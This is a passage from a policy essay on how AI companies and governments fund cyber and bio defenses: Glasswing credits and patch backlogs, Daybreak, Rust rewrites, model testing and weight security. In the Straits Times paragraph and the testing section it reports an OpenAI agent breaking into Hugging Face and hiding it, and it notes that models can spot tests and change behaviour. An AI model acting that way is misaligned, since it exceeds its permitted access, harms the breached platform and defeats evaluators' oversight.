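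Nearly all of the money came as credits, with cash making up about 3% of the $139 million. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and gave $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. A further $35 million for open-source security, announced in August, is also in credits.

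A credit usually costs the seller less than its face value. Once the Glasswing credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. If running the model cost Anthropic a hypothetical 40% of those prices, the $135 million in credits would cost it $54 million. Microsoft and JPMorganChase could have paid full price, so the offer was valuable to them because it let them use the model.

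### What Glasswing found and what developers fixed

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month, Anthropic reported in May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows how far those findings progressed. Most of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

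| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day, and developers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, patching the waiting flaws alone would take nearly four years. The rate may rise, because many of the reports were recent.

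Checking the flaws was the first bottleneck. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce each flaw and write it up. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of them had reached developers. Anthropic sent developers another 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases because they had asked for everything at once. Other developers had asked the company in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

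In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends its reports to developers without human review. The company caps its liability at $1,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had assessed 34 of them by early November, and 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

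The harshest public count comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. It counts 217 fixed flaws, with only 15 added in two months. These figures are almost certainly too low. They come from a public ledger in which Anthropic marks the progress of each finding, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September and 629 in November, an increase of about 200 over the same period. VulnCheck's researcher pointed out the mismatch himself in September, and he has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

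VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a project that gets flaws repaired before attackers use them would produce the same number.

Its other criticisms are harder to dismiss. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, which suggests that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model and the software's own developers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way. An overworked volunteer who trusts the model's ratings may fix less serious flaws first.

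Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, about 100 a day. Anthropic says this is because companies have staff and control their code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

This makes the mix of credits and cash look wrong for open-source software. Suppose a developer needs eight hours to check a report and release a repair, and charges $100 an hour. Working through all 37,966 candidates would then cost about $30 million, less than a third of the Glasswing credits. Credits can't pay these developers, though cash wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because few people know any one project well enough to repair it.

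### OpenAI's billion dollars in six months

OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. Daybreak Blue lets verified defenders use the company's main models for common security work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for riskier tasks, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. On September 3, 2026, the company announced a $1 billion commitment for organizations with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source developers, starting in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such organizations have long lacked the budget, staff and time for security.

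The money is again mostly credit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, although the commitment also covers training and technical support. Subsidized access can still cost money. A week later, OpenAI offered every verified US government body Daybreak Blue at half the list price. If the $1 billion includes such discounts, the size of the subsidy depends on whether OpenAI counts the full list price or only the half it gives up, which the announcement does not specify.

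OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion of credit within six months. If 10,000 organizations shared it equally, each would have $100,000, or nearly $4,000 a week. A large bank could easily use that much, but a water company with one computer technician would struggle to read the results, let alone act on them.

The company recognizes the problem and is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, to train defenders and help them decide which findings matter. But it set a target for how quickly defenders use credits, not for how many flaws they repair. Halfway through the six months, it does not appear to have published figures for either.

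OpenAI's best example of access leading to protection came earlier, when it offered up to $1 million in free credits and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. The company says teams found problems, wrote patches and confirmed that the patches worked while the water kept running. It did not say how many utilities or repairs were involved, so the example shows that the approach can work but not how often.

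### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose resources come from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, can give money for people and equipment, which the credits can't cover. It has pledged a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and research on curing diseases, but it hasn't published how it will divide the money or a deadline for spending it. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion across all its programs in the first year.

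Zaremba, who leads the resilience program, named four areas: defenses against engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In cybersecurity, the Foundation plans to focus on organizations that can't afford to defend themselves, much as Daybreak does. Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in initial grants and would announce them soon. Those grants amount to about half of one percent of the $25 billion.

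On October 1, the OpenAI Foundation's front page still listed Zaremba's essay as its latest resilience news and named no resilience grantees, although the foundation had by then announced projects in health data and in weather forecasting for farmers. Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't judge how much of the $130 million will pay for research and how much for the last steps, such as installing repairs.

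### From a patch to a protected system

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

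By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The AI work had gone well and the fix was free, but protection still depended on millions of website owners. The BBC has staff who can restrict a site overnight, while the owner of a small shop may not know that the shop's website uses PHP.

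Rushing to fix flaws can also cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) covered a week of failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by an attack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the hurried patching of flaws that AI had found.

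An organization therefore has to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of an outage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day without a patch carries a 0.1% chance of an attack costing $10 million, an expected loss of $10,000 a day. Installing the patch untested carries a 2% chance of an outage costing $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. If testing removes the outage risk, it is worth delaying the patch by up to two days. If AI doubles the chance of an attack, testing is worth a delay of only one day. Organizations that can test quickly benefit most from faster patches.

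Most organizations take far longer than two days. Moody's found that they typically need three months to patch even flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. The US deputy health secretary put the average for health care at 491 days, and Constantin notes that known flaws in power grids and water systems can stay unpatched for years.

Anthropic started a program for operators of critical infrastructure in October, with 11 partners that include Hitachi, Rockwell Automation and several security firms. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it was unclear how the partners would test repairs without disrupting utilities, or who would pay for the computing. Anthropic (2026) conceded at the launch that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that AI cannot fix many of the problems in defending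 infrastructure.

These delays use up most of the head start that early access provides. Sabin wrote in October, about 26 weeks after Glasswing began, that hackers were gaining access to similar capabilities. Developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and installation takes perhaps 13 more. A report therefore had to reach developers within about 11 weeks, by late June, for most users to be safe in time. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22 and 5,087 by November, so a large share probably came too late. Faster scanning would have helped little, because reports were held up until people could check them.

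From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days before disclosing serious flaws, down from the industry's usual 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline pushes developers to hurry but leaves less time for a patch to spread before attackers can read about the flaw.

### Who chooses whom to protect

Speed is the best argument for letting AI companies fund defense this way. Glasswing's partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project, whereas an ordinary federal grant can take 20 months. Only Anthropic had the model, so early access gave partners, including those that didn't need the credits, help that no government or charity could have offered.

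The seller also decides who gets protected. Anthropic began with organizations whose software reaches the most people, and OpenAI's September program began with those least able to pay. Both choices are defensible, since a repair to Firefox protects everyone who updates it, but choosing by reach would miss a water company's old control system. Neither choice went through a public process. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest does not guarantee eligibility, funding or a timeline.

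Anthropic's reason for choosing users is that the same abilities help attackers, so somebody has to vet who gets access. That person or body does not necessarily have to be the seller. The pneumococcal vaccine commitment let an independent committee judge which vaccines qualified, and Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term.

Defenders may also come to depend on the companies. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* argues that the project ties large institutions to Anthropic's models and tools and supports its stock market listing. The listing came in November, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. A utility that has organized its security work around free credits will have to pay, switch tools or stop the work when the credits end, and small utilities are the least able to do any of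 these.

AI tools can also bring new weaknesses. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in other companies' software built on a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to computer systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of the others had not been fixed. Alt Security did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

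Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", disputed that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had already explained in its May update that publishing details before users have installed the patches would put them at risk. This is a good reason to withhold the flaws themselves, but it doesn't explain why the ledger and the dashboard disagree about how many have been fixed. The project can be good publicity and still have real benefits, and even VulnCheck accepts that AI is effective at finding flaws.

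The companies are also paying to limit a danger that they help create. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported the pledge alongside an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic has responded to the wider criticism by arguing that many companies will soon have equally capable models, so withholding its own would not remove the danger. If that is true, it strengthens the case for arming defenders early. But every AI company could make the same argument, so it gives none of them a reason to slow down.

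Making the companies pay seems fair, much as a chemical plant should pay for its own safety equipment. But a regulator tells the plant what to install and inspects it afterwards, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide how much to contribute, contribute mostly their own products, and choose which results to publish. A government that wanted more could ask them to report repairs instead of findings, and to give part of each pledge in cash to the people who have to make the repairs.

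## Which structure fits which AI defense

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly gave defenders credits because credits were what the companies had to give. A government or charity can choose from more funding structures, and five questions help narrow the choice.

1. Can the funder write success into a contract and test it? If so, a prize or a purchase commitment lets anyone compete. If not, somebody has to judge the work as it goes along, which means grants or a program manager.
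2. How far is the technology from use? Early work needs money in advance, because few teams can wait years to be paid. Nearly finished work needs money for production and installation.
3. Has anyone committed to buy it? Without a buyer, more research money mostly leads to more abandoned prototypes.
4. Does each extra unit cost much? Masks need factories and warehouses. Software needs one good version and many people to install it.
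5. How soon will it be out of date? If the answer is months, the funder should pay for a team that keeps renewing the defense.

The table gives rough answers for five defenses.

| Defense | Can a contract test success? | Distance from use | Committed buyers | Cost of an extra unit | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools that find and fix software flaws | Yes, by counting repairs that developers accept | In use | Large companies, but few small utilities or volunteers | Little computing, much labor | Within months |
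| Rewritten or mathematically verified code | Mostly | Rewriting is in use, proofs are still rare | Few | Almost nothing | Slowly, with upkeep |
| Independent tests and monitors for AI models | Poorly | In use but unreliable | AI companies and a few governments | Little | Within months |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Partly | Designs and draft standards | AI companies, up to a point | A secure data center | Over years |
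| Air disinfection, masks and early detection | Yes for masks, less easily for the others | Masks are in use, the others mostly at small scale | Governments, irregularly | A device, a mask or a laboratory run | Over years |

### What changes when the product is software

A drug license gives a funder a definition of success, a judgment from someone other than the buyer, and a result that doctors trust. Software has no such step, which saves months, but the sponsor has to write the standard and find someone independent to apply it. VaxGen's anthrax contract showed how badly a deal can go when a company signs before the standard exists.

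Because software costs almost nothing to copy, the sponsor pays one price for a result instead of a price per copy. Gavi could top up the price of each vaccine dose because each dose cost something to make and went to a child. A payment per copy of free software would reward downloads, which anyone can generate by the million with a short script. In the break-even formula for purchase commitments, the cost per unit is almost zero, so the quantity no longer matters and the price has to be at least the development cost divided by the chance of success.

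Long-term payment promises don't work for AI defenses that quickly become obsolete. For example, a specification for an AI monitor written in 2026 would be outdated by the time a funder paid out on it in 2036.

Private firms may also build the tool anyway. In September 2026 the security company HiddenLayer raised $100 million to protect AI systems while they run (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Anthrax vaccines don't attract that much private investment. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that lose them customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, and to neglect costly basic research and defenses against hostile states. A funder should start with the neglected work. Otherwise it may have to cancel a program, as ARIA did with an £18 million competition that commercial models had made pointless.

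### AI tools that find and fix flaws

Public money is no longer needed to find software flaws, so the best structure is a payment for each repair that a developer has accepted and released, much as DARPA paid $10,000 a flaw after its AI Cyber Challenge. The sponsor should also pay the maintainers of the most widely used projects each year. Hospitals and water companies instead need contracts for crews that test and install updates.

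About 4,500 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source developers were still unpatched in November. Paying $2,000 per patch, split evenly between its writer and the developer who reviews it, would cost $9 million, less than a tenth of the credits in Project Glasswing.

Paying per repair rewards developers for flaws in their code. A developer who writes careful code earns nothing, and a dishonest one could plant mistakes and get paid to fix them. Yearly pay should therefore make up most of a maintainer's income, and reviewers should earn the same whether they accept or reject a patch. The sponsor could also refuse to pay for flaws in code less than a year old, though some real flaws would then be fixed only if developers chose to do it unpaid.

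### Rewriting and proving critical code

Another approach is to remove a whole class of flaws at once. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers use such mistakes to take control. Rust, a newer programming language, is memory-safe, which means its compiler rejects nearly all code that could make these memory errors.

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes translating 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. A focused research organization would pick libraries (shared components that other programs depend on) with few maintainers. AI would translate each library and improve its structure. Engineers would review the new version, test it against the old one, and help developers and Linux distributors switch. The budget is $100 million over about five years, with $50 to $75 million from the US government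 and 30 to 40% from technology companies. IFP would measure adoption as well as the number of translations.

IFP's budget works out to a dollar a line. In a keynote at the NDSS security conference, Wallach (2026) cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, which is a thousand times more per line. But someone recently used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust for a reported $8,600. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, counted 185,000 lines of C in the original, so the translation cost under 5 cents a line. At that rate, translating 100 million lines would cost less than $5 million, and nearly all of IFP's budget would go to checking the code and persuading people to use it.

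The project has so far won only exploratory grants. Companies have moved faster on code they control. AI agents translated 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). The Ubuntu operating system now uses Rust versions of its basic commands, and its maker, Canonical, is paying for a three-year doctoral project to automate more translation from C to Rust (Rudra, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*, 2026).

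Critics object that rewriting software in Rust removes one kind of mistake and adds others. An audit of Ubuntu's new commands found 113 problems, none of them a memory error. In one, a mistyped command could stop every program the user was allowed to stop. Stenberg, who leads curl, reports that 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl in 2026, or 17%, came from mistakes that Rust would probably have prevented. IFP assumed 70% when it estimated that the project would save about $2 billion. At 17%, the savings would be about $500 million, before subtracting the cost of new mistakes.

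But curl is unusually well tested. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, thinks Rust would have caught 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. The share Rust would prevent evidently varies a lot, so a funder should measure it for each library before paying for a rewrite. Android is weaker evidence for the Great Refactor than it looks, because the Great Refactor is about old code. IFP cites the fall in Android's memory-safety flaws from about 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, but Google's analysis ties that fall to new and actively developed code.

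IFP also wants libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to show that a translation is correct. These requirements are hard to meet together because neglected projects seldom have good tests.

Mathematical proof can rule out logic errors that Rust cannot, but it is further from use, so managed research programs suit it for now. DARPA funds work on translating C to Rust, and the team described in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) wants its translations to be ready for formal verification. The next step should be purchasing rules that require a stated level of proof, as the Pentagon's software office has proposed. The best argument against spending heavily today is the Institute for Progress's view that AI may soon make proofs much cheaper. Ammann acknowledges that the upkeep of ARIA's tools is another open question.

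### Few proposals to buy in advance

Rewriting is one of the few AI defenses whose result a sponsor could promise to buy. Few proposals for advance purchases of AI safety or security technology have been published, and those lack detail. Kraprayoon recommends advance market commitments for secure computing clusters large enough to train big models, but gives no price, quantity or specification. *Assuring growth* (2024), from the British think tank Social Market Foundation, proposed £50 million for prizes and milestone payments for tools that check AI systems, which is pull funding but not a promise to buy.

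In August 2026 Britain came closer by opening a competition, run with its National Cyber Security Centre, for ways to test the security of AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) lists contracts of £250,000 to £10 million, mostly around £1 to £3 million, with possible payment up front for small companies. The companies keep their intellectual property. But the scheme covers only development and pilots, so a company with a successful pilot still has to find a buyer.

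Britain's real advance commitment in AI is for chips. The government has promised £150 million for novel designs in *A decisive shift to power British AI*. An earlier version, described in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, copied the way Britain bought COVID-19 vaccines. It required chips to meet set performance standards, which is practical because a judge can measure a chip's speed and power use in an afternoon.

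The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, says advance market commitments work best when the basic research is done, the technical milestones are well understood and several competitors could succeed. AI safety has competitors, but nobody can state the milestones. For example, a contract might pay for a model that deceived nobody in 10,000 tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* points out that some models can detect that they are being tested and change what they do, so the contract might reward the model best at spotting tests. A contract for a monitor would have a similar problem, since attackers will study any published standard and look for attacks it doesn't cover.

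A rewritten library avoids most of these difficulties because the old library serves as the specification. The new one should do the same thing without the memory errors.

### A purchase commitment for memory-safe libraries

The design below is hypothetical, and its prices and odds are invented. A government or foundation deposits the money with an outside institution, as donors did for pneumococcal vaccines. An expert panel lists 50 C or C++ libraries that are used in many products, process untrusted data (images, fonts, compressed files), and have few maintainers. Memory errors must also have caused at least half of each library's past vulnerabilities. Based on its 2026 record, curl would not qualify.

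The fund pays security engineers who have no stake in any bidder to judge the results. A replacement has to pass the old library's tests and then match its output on millions of random inputs that the judges keep secret. Google used this kind of comparison, called differential fuzzing, when it rewrote the image library giflib. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version kept its speed but that the AI translation needed human oversight. The contract should therefore also limit any slowdown, for example to 10%, and require an outside audit for new logic errors. The judges also have to decide what happens when the two versions differ because the old one was wrong.

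Passing the tests earns only part of the money. The rest depends on at least three of five named systems, such as Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, Android and a major browser, using the replacement by default for twelve months. This condition helps keep money from going to useless products, as copayments did for vaccines. Switching takes work, and the systems' maintainers get the complaints if something breaks, so they are unlikely to adopt a useless product.

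To set the price, suppose rewriting a 50,000-line library costs a team $600,000. At curl's rate, the AI would account for less than $3,000 of this, and people and audits for the rest. If the chance of adoption is 40%, the team needs at least $1.5 million on success. If it also waits two years for the money and its investors want 20% a year, it needs $2.16 million.

Splitting the payment lowers the price. Suppose the team has an 80% chance of passing the tests after one year, gets $300,000 if it passes, and gets the rest if its replacement is adopted a year later. The adoption payment then has to be $1.44 million, for a total of $1.74 million. The sponsor expects to spend about $820,000 per library attempted, or $41 million for all 50, and to end up with 20 adopted replacements.

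A real sponsor won't know the team's costs, which are also falling as AI improves. It could start by offering a total of $500,000 for each library, then raise the offer by $250,000 every quarter until a team signs up. That team would get the library to itself for a year, so rivals don't duplicate the work. A team that waits for a higher price risks losing the library to another team.

Bidders would find ways to game the contract, and the sponsor can block the obvious ones.

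- A price per line would reward bloat, and the Rust version of curl already has 340,000 lines where the original had 185,000. A fixed price per library avoids this.
- A team could wrap the old C code in a thin layer of Rust. An analysis published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre looked at three projects written in memory-safe languages and found that each depended on components that were not memory-safe. The rule should therefore cover everything the library needs to run, and the team should have to justify every place where it switches Rust's checks off.
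- Tuning the code to the published tests is easy for an AI agent that can read them, which is why the judges keep some inputs secret.
- Paying a distributor to switch would fake adoption. Requiring three separate systems makes this harder, and bidders should have to disclose any payments.
- The worst case is an attacker who enters in order to put a hidden weakness into millions of computers. The sponsor would need to know who the bidders are, which volunteers who work under pseudonyms will dislike.

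Sponsors are most likely to forget upkeep. During the roughly three weeks AI agents took to copy curl, curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs, and the copy had none of those fixes. The fund could pay $100,000 a year per adopted library for five years, as long as the library remains a default and its team repairs security flaws within 30 days. For 20 libraries, this adds $10 million, bringing the total to $51 million.

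After five years, someone else has to pay. Ideally, the original developers would adopt the Rust version as their next release, so that only one version needs maintaining, and they should get the maintenance money if they do. Some won't know Rust, which IFP recognizes as a barrier. If the developers don't adopt it, the companies whose products contain the library would have to contribute, and they have been slow to do so.

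In the example, each adopted library costs about $2.5 million, or $51 per line, compared with $1 per line in IFP's budget. The inputs are invented, so the example does not refute that budget, but it shows that $1 per line is enough only if AI takes over most of the human review, which IFP itself calls the bottleneck.

The most serious objection is that the fund would pay for work that companies would have done without it. Google rewrote giflib without a prize. If companies would have replaced half of the 20 libraries anyway, each extra replacement costs about $5 million. The rising price helps a little, since a company that plans to do the work regardless should accept an early, low offer. The panel could also drop any library whose replacement somebody has already announced.

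### Tests and monitors for AI models

Independent testers of AI models depend on developers for access. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing can also go wrong. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that competition pushes companies to put new abilities ahead of research on reliability, and wants Congress to fund reliability research.

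Grants and managed programs such as AI Forge suit the search for new methods, since nobody can yet write the specification. Running the tests fits a subscription like Britain's antibiotic contracts. The funder would pay several testing organizations a fixed yearly fee, whatever they find, and they would revise their tests with each new model. Paying five organizations $10 million each would cost $50 million a year, half as much as the Glasswing credits. The money should come from a government or a levy on AI companies, because a tester whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient.

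Prizes could work for detecting hidden bad behavior in models. A sponsor could train such behavior into a model and pay the teams that detect it, much as the AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws for teams to find. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) includes a related proposal for a Defense Department exercise in which some teams attack models and others defend them. Planted behavior may be easier to find than behavior that emerges by accident, so the scores would probably overstate how well the detectors work.

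Paying for tests could create false reassurance, because a company could advertise that its model had passed when the model had merely recognized the test. The contracts should therefore pay for reports of what went wrong and offer no certificate. This makes them less attractive to companies, which is a drawback while access to their models remains voluntary.

### Protecting model weights from theft

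A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies them has the model. The research institute RAND rates their protection on five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that both companies are at or just below level 3, which stops ordinary criminals.

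The specification is taking shape. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* followed in August with a design for data centers that run trained models at level 5. Some components are less mature. According to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the public demonstration of one such lock used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips.

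AI companies will pay for some protection, but less than the public would want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1% and costs $300 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the security is worth $80 million a year to the company. If a theft would also cost the public $20 billion, the security is worth another $800 million a year to the public. The company won't buy it without a subsidy of $220 million a year or a law requiring it.

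A milestone program fits the first level 5 facility, because the design is new and each building is expensive. The government could release the final payment only after its own hackers had failed to extract the weights for an agreed number of weeks, as in DARPA's helicopter test. This would show only that one team had failed, and a foreign intelligence service might have more time and better methods. The government should be the first customer, since it has its own sensitive AI work to protect. Kraprayoon's advance market commitment makes most sense after that, when the government could promise to rent space in any further facility that meets the standard. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that a standard would let governments write security into their purchasing and export rules.

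Many people will object to spending public money to help companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more protect their own property. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, reply that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility. The example above supports them on how much the public has at stake, but a law requiring the companies to protect themselves would also serve that interest, and they can afford to comply. Starting in January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to protect their model weights (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). A reasonable split is for companies to pay for what the law requires and for governments to pay for the first facilities that go beyond it.

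### Physical protection against engineered germs

Unlike vaccines, air disinfection, masks and early detection work without anyone knowing the germ in advance, but they are slow to deploy. The Institute for Progress expects that a deadly engineered virus could spread faster than these defenses could be put in place, so the funding has to come well before an outbreak.

Air disinfection includes better filters, disinfecting vapors, and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms. IFP has asked for projects to bring these to commercial scale, but its request does not name a buyer. Buyers want to know how many infections a far-UVC lamp prevents, which is much harder to test than how fast it kills germs in a laboratory.

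Suppose 40% of pupils catch a respiratory infection in a winter, a fifth of those infections happen at school, and classroom lamps prevent half of the school infections. Total infections then fall by a tenth, from 40% of pupils to 36%. A trial would need about 2,300 pupils in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this drop. A trial of a drug that halved all infections would need about 80. The lamp trial would have to be larger than 2,300 per group, because whole schools get the lamps and pupils in one school infect each other.

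Lamp makers are unlikely to pay for such trials because the results would help their rivals as much as themselves. A government should therefore fund the trials directly and, if they succeed, commit to equipping the schools, hospitals and barracks it owns, with payments tied to how many lamps a maker can supply each year. Fewer winter colds would be a benefit every year, so the budget is more likely to last than one for smallpox pills. If the trials show only a small effect, the government loses just what it spent on them.

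Detecting new germs early is a service that funders should pay for by the year, because a laboratory that sequences sewage every week is useful only while it keeps running. Most years will bring no discovery, so officials looking for savings may cut the funding. Tracking flu and other ordinary diseases with the same samples would give the laboratory something to report.

Masks suit a mix of rotating stock and standby manufacturing capacity, and AI could improve the timing of purchases. The Institute for Progress suggests that signs of dangerous biological abilities in early versions of new AI models could trigger a build-up of protective equipment. Keeping 500 million masks in stock costs $100 million a year if each mask costs $1 and lasts five years. A government might instead pay manufacturers a hypothetical $10 million a year for the right to order that many at a fixed price, and place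 the order if a warning came.

This saves money only if the warning arrives months before an attack. The warning also depends on AI companies looking for these abilities and reporting them promptly, and a developer in another country might do neither. A government that relied on the warning alone would risk repeating the mask shortage of 2020, so it should still keep a few months' supply in the warehouse.
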